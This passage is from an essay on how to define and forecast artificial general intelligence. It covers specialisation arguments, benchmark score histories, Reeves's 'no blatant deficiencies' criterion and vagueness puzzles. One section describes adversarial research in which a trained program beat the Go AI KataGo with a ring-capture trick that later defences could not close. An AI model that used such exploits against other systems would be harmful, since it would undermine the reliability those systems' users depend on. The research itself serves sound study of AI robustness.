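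This claim is plausible for machines with equal resources. Suppose that skill at a task depends only on how much computing capacity a system devotes to it. A generalist that divides 100 units equally among ten tasks has 10 for each, so it loses at every task to a specialist that devotes 100 units to that task. But the generalist would still beat a person with the equivalent of 5 units per task at all ten. Trade-offs make a general AI worse than specialised AIs with the same resources, but Kelly's argument requires it to be worse than people, who are also generalists with limited brains.

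Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a longer version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They start with the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method works best on every possible problem. A method does well on problems that fit its assumptions, but those assumptions will be wrong for other problems. If a system spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each would approach zero.

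Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on the results of training one model on several tasks. This can help if the tasks have a common structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", where tasks compete for the same capacity and performance gets worse. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training aimed at that one problem. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

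The theorem can't show that humans will stay ahead of AI, because it covers every possible problem, including countless ones that nobody will ever face, and it limits human brains as much as computers. Goldfeder and colleagues make the second point themselves, arguing that evolution specialised people for survival and that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of a good program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The dispute is about whether to call people general, and neither answer would keep them ahead of AI at any particular task.

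Negative transfer is more relevant because it affects real systems. The benchmark studies suggest it isn't the main influence on today's models, though, since models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. Bigger budgets may hide some trade-offs, and Epoch AI's finding that Claude models were good at computer tasks but weaker at vision suggests that a company's priorities still affect what its models do well. But developers can reduce the conflict between tasks by sending each query to a specialised part of a model, a technique that Goldfeder and colleagues describe. They claim only that a combined system is unlikely to match a specialised protein model unless it recovers some specialisation internally.

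Their own goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is hard to reconcile with a permanent mixture of strengths and weaknesses. They define it as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Such a system might be worse than people at a task it hadn't yet learned, but only until somebody gave it a reason and the means to learn it.

### Why they might close

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, estimate how hard it will be to close the gap in each domain where GPT-5 lost points. They judge whether each gap will take ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Khoja also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, so he is forecasting results on a test he helped create.

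They expect ordinary work to close almost every gap. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent in August 2025, closing about 60 percent of the gap to the human average of 88.9 percent. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are in a space, the score rose from 38.8 to 59.7 percent, still below the human average.

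Khoja and Hiscott think AI's weakness with sound is mostly a matter of priorities. The startup Sesame AI had built far better voice models than the largest AI companies had, which suggests that the larger companies could catch up if they chose to. Khoja and Hiscott think hallucination is also tractable, because some companies' models hallucinate much less than others.

Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. The IntPhys 2 test measures whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help here too, but had no improving scores to support this. They mention that LeCun and others think this ability may need more fundamental advances.

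Long-term memory storage is the exception in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast. Current models stop changing when training ends, and Khoja and Hiscott think only a breakthrough will let models keep learning over months of use. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, partly because the large companies are working on the problem. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

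A score above 95 would require real progress on memory, because a system that loses fewer than 5 points in total must score more than 5 out of 10 in every domain. But the system could still have weaknesses. Keeping a musical beat and judging simple patterns in music are worth 1 point each, so it could fail at both and still pass. Kelly's prediction that people will always be better at something could therefore still be true of a system that passed Khoja's threshold.

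The record of the past three years suggests that AI's weaknesses are closing, at least in work that people do at a computer. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* collects several examples from the AI Index. Another example is FrontierMath's Tier 4, where the best score at launch was about 5 percent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

| Test | What a system has to do | Earlier score | Later score |
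|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) |
| GAIA | Act as a general assistant | about 20% | 74.5% |
| MLE-bench | Engineer machine-learning systems | 17% (2024) | about 65% (early 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 60% | nearly 100% (a year later) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

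Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that models also gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Anyone who cited these tests in 2023 or 2024 as evidence of a lasting human advantage would have been proved wrong within about three years.

Progress on the tests in the table may have been fast because each task ends in a result that someone can check fairly quickly, such as a correct answer or a working program, so developers soon learn whether a change to a model has helped. It takes much longer to find out whether a system has learned from a year in a job. That may be one reason why mathematics went from a weakness to a strength in two years while memory storage stayed at zero. This delay makes slow progress on memory likely, but it's not a reason to think that progress will never come.

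Researchers often build tests out of whatever current models get wrong, so new failures tend to appear as old ones disappear. This makes it hard to tell from the list of current failures alone whether AI is running out of weaknesses or researchers are getting better at finding them. A better sign would be how unusual a question has to be before a model fails and most people succeed. Models still failed on questions about clocks in 2026, and clocks are not unusual, so by that measure AI still had a long way to go.

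### Whether a team of specialists counts

Kelly's prediction is only about single entities. If AI develops as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, with many specialist systems and engineered coordination between them, the prediction could remain true of each system even if together they were better than people at everything.

The philosopher Kilov argues in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that a machine built from millions of narrow skills would be a general intelligence. Kilov calls it an "archipelago of experts", highly competent in each skill but with few connections between them. Human expertise is also narrow and breaks easily, yet we call it intelligence, so Kilov thinks we should say the same of such a machine.

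Much of the evidence comes from studies of experts in unfamiliar situations. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting.

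Ordinary people are not very good at applying ideas from one subject to another either. In a classic experiment, volunteers read about a general who splits an army into small groups that converge on a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant.

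Kilov is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, one formula that describes gravity, electric force and how sound fades with distance. On their view, a huge collection of calculators could do a great deal without being intelligent, because it would need a new part for every new problem. Kilov concedes that people sometimes come up with ideas this general, but argues that they do so too rarely for it to be the test of intelligence, since most human thinking would fail it.

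The studies make a good case that narrow skills can count as intelligence, but they're less convincing about how a collection of such skills is coordinated. A radiologist who is poor at finding Waldo also drives to work, notices that a colleague is upset and knows when to ask a cardiologist for help. One person has all these skills and chooses between them. A collection of unconnected AI skills would need someone or something else to choose between them, and if a human does that, the collection isn't doing everything better than people.

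In simple cases, we can calculate how much a collection of programs loses through poor coordination. Suppose one program scores 90 at arithmetic and 30 at reading scenes, another scores 20 and 80, and a person scores 50 at both. Each program is worse than the person at one task. If a third program sends every task to the right specialist, the team scores 90 and 80, beating the person at both. If the third program picks the wrong specialist a tenth of the time, the team still averages 83 and 75.

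Tasks that need several skills in turn are harder, because any handover can fail. If a job passes between specialists ten times and each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. Companies have the same problem and manage it with checks, meetings and someone in charge.

When comparing AI with people, whether a system can complete a task without a person directing its parts matters more than how many models it contains. The Navier–Stokes proof is a modest example. AGI Society rightly warns against crediting GPT-6 Astra with a discovery that another model made. But if one system had assigned the discovery to the other model and the checking to Astra, it would be reasonable to credit that system with both.

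## Defining AGI as the point where no blatant deficiencies remain

Someone who cites a misread clock as proof that AI isn't generally intelligent is relying on a standard, usually without stating it: a generally intelligent machine wouldn't fail at something so easy. Daniel Reeves turned this standard into a definition. Readers of AGI Friday had objected that AI's abilities were too uneven to compare with ours, since systems that were superhuman at chess were hopeless as employees, even remote ones. Reeves replied with two claims:

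1. The overall capability of AI is increasing.
2. At some point it reaches AGI, which has arrived once we "can no longer identify" any respect in which AI is less intelligent, less capable or less agentic than humans.

The same post also defines AGI more loosely, as the point where no "blatant deficiencies" remain. These are obvious, easily shown ways in which an AI is less capable than ordinary humans. If a machine misses one more misprint per hundred pages than a typical proofreader, careful testing could reveal the deficiency, but it wouldn't be blatant.

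### A floor instead of a total

Take the earlier machine that scores 90, 80, 70 and 30 against a person who scores 50 on everything. It fails Reeves's test because of the 30, and no improvement in the other three scores can help it. If the 30 rises to 50, it passes. In symbols, with aᵢ for the machine's level at ability i and hᵢ for the human level, the strict version of the definition requires

aᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every i

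On a weighted score, a machine surpasses humans when Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ and hᵢ are the machine and human scores on each ability, and someone has to choose the weights wᵢ. Reeves's condition has no weights. It sets a minimum level that the machine must reach on even its weakest abilities. It doesn't add arithmetic scores to writing scores, so the two don't need a common unit, and marking one ability out of 1,000 instead of 100 changes nothing. Splitting an ability into three may reveal a weakness that the average had hidden, but it can't make a known weakness count three times.

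A machine that is at least as good as people at everything, and better at even one thing, dominates them, which rules out Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival Model Y. The looser condition, that no blatant deficiencies remain, does not guarantee dominance. A machine could meet it while being slightly behind people at several things, and a score that gave those things nearly all the weight would still put people ahead.

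Reeves's first claim mentions "overall capability", but it doesn't require a single scale. If each generation of AI is at least as good as the last at everything and better at something, then overall capability has risen however we weight the different abilities.

### Two neighbouring definitions

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, has similarly proposed that AGI will have arrived when creating tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI "becomes outright impossible" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). Like Reeves, Chollet looks for remaining failures rather than adding up successes. But his criterion covers only tasks that people find easy, so a machine that couldn't plan a heart operation might still meet it.

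Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), instead grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system earns a general rating at a given level by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, even though it was already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

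| | Reeves | Chollet | Competent AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count | Anything people might do better | Tasks that are easy for people | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| Comparison group | Humans, not further specified | People in general | The median skilled adult |
| Failures allowed | None that anyone can identify | None that anyone can build a test from | Any number, if the system passes most tasks |

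Suppose a list has 100 tasks and "most" means more than half. A machine that matches the median skilled adult on 51 tasks and fails completely at the other 49 is a Competent AGI, but it fails Reeves's test. It also fails Chollet's if any of the 49 are easy for people. A machine that does every easy thing as well as an ordinary person, but practises law, medicine and accounting like a beginner, could meet Chollet's criterion without being Competent.

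Counting tasks also brings back the problem of weights. Each task on the list counts once, so the first machine would lose its rating if someone divided one of the 49 failures into five smaller tasks. Morris and colleagues recognise that classifying systems unambiguously requires a standard set of tasks. They ask "what tasks?" and "which people?" about an older definition by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors.

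### Looking for tasks that people find easy

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (2024) tested each puzzle on about ten people recruited online, who had three attempts apiece. At least one person solved the puzzle in 98.8 percent of cases, and at least three did in more than 90 percent. No AI model at the time solved nearly as many.

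AI systems took about five years to score well on the puzzles, and less than two to score well on the next version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and the best score was 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the scoring compares how many actions a system needs on each level with how many people need when they first play it. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently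 as the human baseline.

Leading models scored 0.51 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch and 7.78 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal gives the December scores.

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's usual set-up | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
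| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Passing one of these tests removes one deficiency from the list, which is much less than Chollet's criterion requires. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The criterion depends on whether test designers can keep thinking of new tests. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If most people can't come up with those ideas either, ARC-AGI-4 will be a useful test of AI, but failing it won't count against a machine under Chollet's criterion.

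AI still gets some easy questions wrong, though. Google's Humanity's First Exam collects such questions. (Its lead developer is Oran Kelly, not the essayist Kevin Kelly.) One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) picked such questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. At least one of five leading models had to get a candidate question wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be simple to explain, solvable by common sense or by looking, and shocking for a model to fail. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants.

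The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every attempt at every variant. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model, at 92.4 percent, while another model scored 18.6 percent.

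Requiring consistency lowers any score that isn't already perfect. A model that gets each answer right 97 percent of the time, with mistakes falling at random, gets four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. People would lose marks too, since anyone who counts mugs in hundreds of pictures will occasionally make a mistake. So 85.8 percent is a deficiency in Reeves's sense only if people are more consistent than that on the same questions, which they probably are, given how easy the questions are.

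Kelly and colleagues also chose exam questions that some model had already failed, so the exam is useful for finding deficiencies but not for estimating how common they are in daily use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem because it establishes, independently of model performance, that people can solve its questions. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task, including reading text in images and tracking objects. Models still show consistent weaknesses on them, so deficiencies remain easy to identify, at least in vision.

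### Who decides which deficiencies count?

Reeves's definition needs no weights, but somebody still has to decide which failures count as deficiencies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices can't be neutral. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, because all three concepts involve a judgement about what is desirable. They think people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things from AI, which is hard to see because they all use the same term. For example, OpenAI's definition prioritises economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no scientific reason for AI research to do the same. They are also somewhat sceptical of the ARC puzzles, because a famous benchmark encourages companies to chase its top score.

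People who disagree about which abilities matter most can all add theirs to Reeves's list. A teacher who values patience with slow pupils and a banker who values skill at spotting fraud don't have to agree on which matters more. AI has to match people at both, so their disagreement makes the standard harder to meet but doesn't make it unclear.

But someone also has to exclude some tasks, or no AI could meet the definition. When Legg wrote in 2023 that AI would soon do better than typical humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed things it still couldn't do, such as coping with unusual situations on the road or summarising a film. Readers added more, and Marcus noted that AI still couldn't pick its nose. Nose-picking is easy to exclude from a list of mental abilities, and so are the rigged games that Leike and Hutter used in their proofs. Cooking in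 a stranger's kitchen is harder to classify, because it takes planning as well as physical ability.

People can also disagree about whom to compare AI with. Marcus accused Legg of lowering the bar from reliable, resourceful intelligence to beating untrained people. He pointed out that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at long multiplication. Legg complained that sceptics now set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass. Reeves compares AI with humans, so a mistake that people make just as often doesn't count as a deficiency.

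The typical human and the best one available can perform very differently. Nearly every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle was solved by at least one person in a group of about ten, while the average person solves about 64 percent. A machine that solves 80 percent does better than the average person but worse than the group. The looser version of Reeves's definition compares the machine with ordinary people, but the strict version needs the word "typical" or "best" added.

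Even a test's official answers can be disputed. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared people's answers with the official ones on several common AI tests and found that they often differed. A model marked wrong on such a question may have answered as most people would. Testers can avoid this mistake by giving people the same questions before calling the model's answer a deficiency. This takes time and money, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

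### A fact about AI, or about the people testing it?

Whether we "can no longer identify" a weakness depends on us as well as on the AI. Taken literally, Reeves's definition would count an AI as AGI if everyone stopped looking for its weaknesses.

Testers can also see a weakness that isn't there. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI then changed the set-up to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, and the score tripled. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

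Others got similar results by adding software around a model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan their moves. They reached about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a competition system that keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with a much smaller model. The 7.78 percent score was accurate for the model as ARC Prize ran it, but a tester who had seen only that score would have underestimated what people could do with the model.

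The definition works better if it separates the condition from the evidence for it. The condition is that the system, as people could use it, has no blatant deficiency. A failed search for deficiencies is evidence that the condition holds, and the evidence is stronger the harder people have looked. If an AI fails at 1 percent of the everyday tasks that people manage, the chance that it would pass 300 such tasks picked at random is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A tester who found no failures in 300 tasks could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

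People who know where AI tends to fail can find rare failures much faster than random testing can. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google paired its exam with a three-week public contest that offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks the best models still fail. If contests like this kept attracting thousands of entrants and no one could claim a prize, that would be good evidence that AI had reached Reeves's point. Chollet's "impossible" needs the same kind of evidence, because a designer's failure to think of a test doesn't prove that none exists.

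### Odd failures that never go away

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who helped Reeves work out the argument, came to agree with most of it but not with this part. His comment on the AGI Friday post was about very skilled AI systems that still do incredibly dumb things, which he thinks is bad for the systems themselves. Very clever people have blind spots too, such as a weakness for conspiracy theories. Easwaran expects capable systems to learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on the light before they enter a dark room. But a system that attempts something really big will have to do some tasks it is very bad at.

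Computer Go provides the best evidence for his view. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using a trick rather than playing well. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo didn't detect the threat in time. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

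KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but the weakness persisted. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

This is awkward for Reeves because Go is a single, well-defined game that programs had played far better than any human for years. If a blatant deficiency can remain there, it is hard to be confident that none will remain across everything people do.

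People also have exploitable weaknesses, which stage magicians and fraudsters rely on. Under Reeves's definition, a trick that fools a machine matters only if it wouldn't fool a person. The ring trick matters, since a decent amateur would see that the stones were in danger. The more promising reply is that KataGo had no blatant deficiency at Go if "blatant" covers only failures that turn up in ordinary use. Nobody playing ordinary games against KataGo noticed the flaw, and Wang and colleagues found it by training a program specifically to beat KataGo.

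One problem with that reply is that once the trick was public, any strong player could use it, which makes the flaw hard to call hidden. Systems that face opponents, such as a bank's fraud detector, also meet deliberate tricks in ordinary use. So Easwaran may be right that AI will never reach this point on the strict version of the definition. On the looser version, AI can reach it while still having weaknesses that a determined opponent could find.

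### Far ahead before the last gap closes

A machine meets Reeves's definition when it catches up with people at the last remaining ability, so that date is the date of AGI. Suppose AI overtakes people at programming in 2026, at persuasion in 2028 and at reading clocks in 2035. AGI then arrives in 2035, nine years after AI overtook people at programming. Adding another ability to the list can delay the date but never bring it forward.

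In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could already prove a famous conjecture but still failed at puzzle games. With abilities this uneven, the first machine without blatant deficiencies will probably be far beyond people at many things, as the reading group on Bostrom's book expected. Anyone waiting for that machine as a warning would therefore be warned very late.

This is a good reason not to use the definition as an alarm, but Reeves introduced it to show that "we've achieved AGI" could mean something even if AI's abilities stay uneven for a long time. It can serve that purpose even if AI meets it late. The Levels of AGI work better as an alarm because they mark several stages along the way. Morris and colleagues also point out that the order in which AI acquires skills may matter for safety. A system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous,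 and its level on most tasks wouldn't reveal the danger.

### Does the point have to come?

Overall capability can rise forever while one ability remains blatantly deficient. Rising capability therefore doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive, although Reeves infers from it that "at some point it happens".

Suppose there are only two abilities, and people score 50 on each. A machine gains 50 points a year on ability A, without limit. On ability B it starts at 20 and each year covers half the remaining distance to 40.

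| Year | Ability A | Ability B | Machine's total | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 35 | 185 | 100 |
| 5 | 300 | 39.4 | 339.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 550 | 39.98 | 589.98 | 100 |

The machine's total passes the human total within a year and keeps growing without limit. Both abilities improve every year, so each year's machine dominates the last. Yet the machine never gets within 10 points of people at ability B, and a tester could identify this deficiency in any year. Reeves's first claim is therefore true of this machine, but the second is false.

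How much this matters depends on how large a gap must be to count as blatant. If it must be more than 12 points, the machine passes in year 4, when its score on ability B reaches 38.75. If a 10-point gap is enough, the machine never passes.

The missing premise is that for each ability on the list, AI will at some point reach the human level and stay there. This is enough if the list is finite, because AGI arrives when AI catches up on the last ability. But if the list is endless, the argument also needs a date by which AI has caught up on all of them. Otherwise, AI could catch up on the first ability in year 1, the second in year 2 and so on, eventually reaching the human level on each one but still falling short on others in every year. Reeves mentions that the facets of intelligence may be unbounded, but treats this only as a reason why the threshold may be hard to locate.

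The missing premise has some support. Human brains are physical objects that do all these things, so human-level performance at each of them is physically possible. Nobody has found an ability at which machines must stop improving before they reach human level. AI has also closed many gaps quickly once a test exposed them, as the ARC scores illustrate.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that learned this well could close its remaining gaps by itself, given the time and opportunity to practise. Whether AI can match humans in every ability would then depend largely on how well it learns. Current systems are weak at this because they keep so little of what they learn after training.

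Predicting that AI will have no blatant deficiencies means predicting how its weakest abilities will improve, which doesn't follow from rising capability alone. It depends partly on what developers choose to work on. A deficiency that doesn't affect their customers may remain because nobody will pay to fix it.

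## Whether the threshold has to be pinpointed

AI may catch up with people so gradually that nobody can name the day it happens. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday, doesn't think this matters. He compares the problem to finding the exact day a newborn human becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, which would be hard, but "at some point it happens".

A threshold can be crossed even if no one can say when. People in Rome once spoke Latin at home and now speak Italian, but no one can name the day the language changed.

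### The child and the chimpanzee

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, both groups were right about 68 percent of the time. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children were right about 74 percent of the time and the chimpanzees about half as often.

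Whether a child of that age is smarter than a chimpanzee depends on which abilities are counted. The two are about equal on the physical problems alone, and the child comes out ahead when the social ones are added. If the test is finding enough food in a forest for a week, the chimpanzee does better, and will for several more years of the child's life.

Nobody argues about whether a newborn human has surpassed a chimpanzee in overall intelligence, or whether an adult has. The adult doesn't have to be better at everything. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto, beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed up on a screen, though he had practised far more. Few people would give that skill enough weight to change their overall judgment.

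### Grains of sand

The puzzle behind Reeves's example is ancient. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains away will end up with a single grain, which is not a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The same reasoning works for the child:

1. On the day of birth, a child is not smarter than an adult chimpanzee.
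2. A single day never makes the difference, so a child who is not smarter on one day is not smarter on the next.
3. So the child is still not smarter on its eighteenth birthday, more than 6,500 days later.

The conclusion is false and step 1 is true, so step 2 must be false. But then the child must become smarter than a chimpanzee from one day to the next. That is hard to believe too, since nothing special happens overnight.

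Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975, offers a solution. It holds that a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, and that the way people use the word doesn't single out one of them. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of these meanings, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose "smarter than a chimpanzee" has just three acceptable precise meanings. On the first, a child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at their second birthday, on the second at their third, and on the third at their fourth.

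| Statement | Crossing at 2 | Crossing at 3 | Crossing at 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child is smarter at six months | false | false | false | definitely false |
| There is a first day on which the child is smarter | true | true | true | definitely true |
| That first day is the third birthday | false | true | false | neither |
| The child is smarter at five | true | true | true | definitely true |

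"There is a first day" is definitely true because there is one under every precise meaning, but no particular day is definitely the first because the day varies with the meaning. D'Ambrosio and Hedden used the same kind of test to compare Bill's health with that of the possible Suzys.

Some philosophers find it odd that there can be a first day even though no day is definitely the first. Timothy Williamson argues instead that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. Others think that a statement like "the child is smarter" becomes true by degrees. Reeves doesn't have to choose between these theories, since all of them are consistent with the claim that a newborn is not smarter than a chimpanzee and an adult is.

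### A moment becomes a period

"Taller than" is usually precise, even though "tall" is vague. When a girl outgrows her brother, careful enough measurements can show which day it happened. If intelligence were a single quantity like height, "smarter than humans" would work the same way, and the only difficulty would be measuring it. If it consists of many abilities, people with perfect measurements can still disagree about when AI surpassed humans, because they weight the abilities differently.

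In the earlier four-ability example, the AI leads the person by an average of 30 points on three abilities but scores 30 to the person's 50 at reading a visual scene. Anyone who denies that the AI is ahead overall has to give scene-reading at least 60 percent of the weight, or at least 75 percent once the AI's score on it rises to 40. Once that score reaches 50, giving scene-reading all the weight produces only a tie.

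Now suppose that reasonable scorers give scene-reading between 50 and 75 percent of the weight, and that the AI improves at it by one point a month. On the scoring most favorable to the AI, it takes the lead when its scene-reading score passes 20, and on the least favorable, when that score passes 40. For the twenty months in between, reasonable people with the same data disagree about whether the AI is smarter than the person.

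The length of this period depends on how uneven the AI is. If its average lead on the other three abilities were 5 points instead of 30, the disagreement would last a little over three months.

### When nobody has seen the far side

The sceptic can fairly answer the chimpanzee example by saying that we know children cross the line because we have met adults. Vagueness about a boundary is harmless only if clear cases lie beyond it, and people disagree about whether there will ever be an AI that is clearly smarter than humans. A man whose hair thins until he is forty and then stops thinning may spend the rest of his life neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. AI could remain a borderline case too. If the AI in the example never scores above 35 at reading scenes, scorers who give that ability more than two-thirds of the weight will keep ranking the person higher.

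The AI could also end the disagreement by getting better at what it already does well. If its average lead on the other three abilities grew from 30 points to more than 45, even the scorer who gives scene-reading 75 percent of the weight would put the AI ahead, with its scene-reading score still stuck at 35. The sceptic can reply that extra skill at arithmetic is worth nothing beyond a certain point. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index likewise gives no credit for any lead beyond a fixed limit. Under such scoring, a large enough weakness could keep the dispute going forever.

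So the sceptic has to predict that AI will stay bad at something to which reasonable people give a lot of weight. Neither the heap paradox nor supervaluationism is evidence for or against that prediction.

### Has it happened already?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that today's large language models are already AGI. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but think that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

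In the University of California's account of the article, Johnson explains that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. A system at the lowest level can hold an ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached the expert level, and that demanding revolutionary discoveries would be unfair because few people ever make one.

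Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin argued that an enormous table of stored answers could produce all the right outputs without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026) similarly argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that the known way in which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without assuming understanding.

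Maudlin's and Vannacci's objections would apply however well the machines performed, so they don't concern where the threshold lies. They also have little bearing on a forecast about performance, because a table of stored answers that outdid every human at every task would be as hard to compete with as a mind that did.

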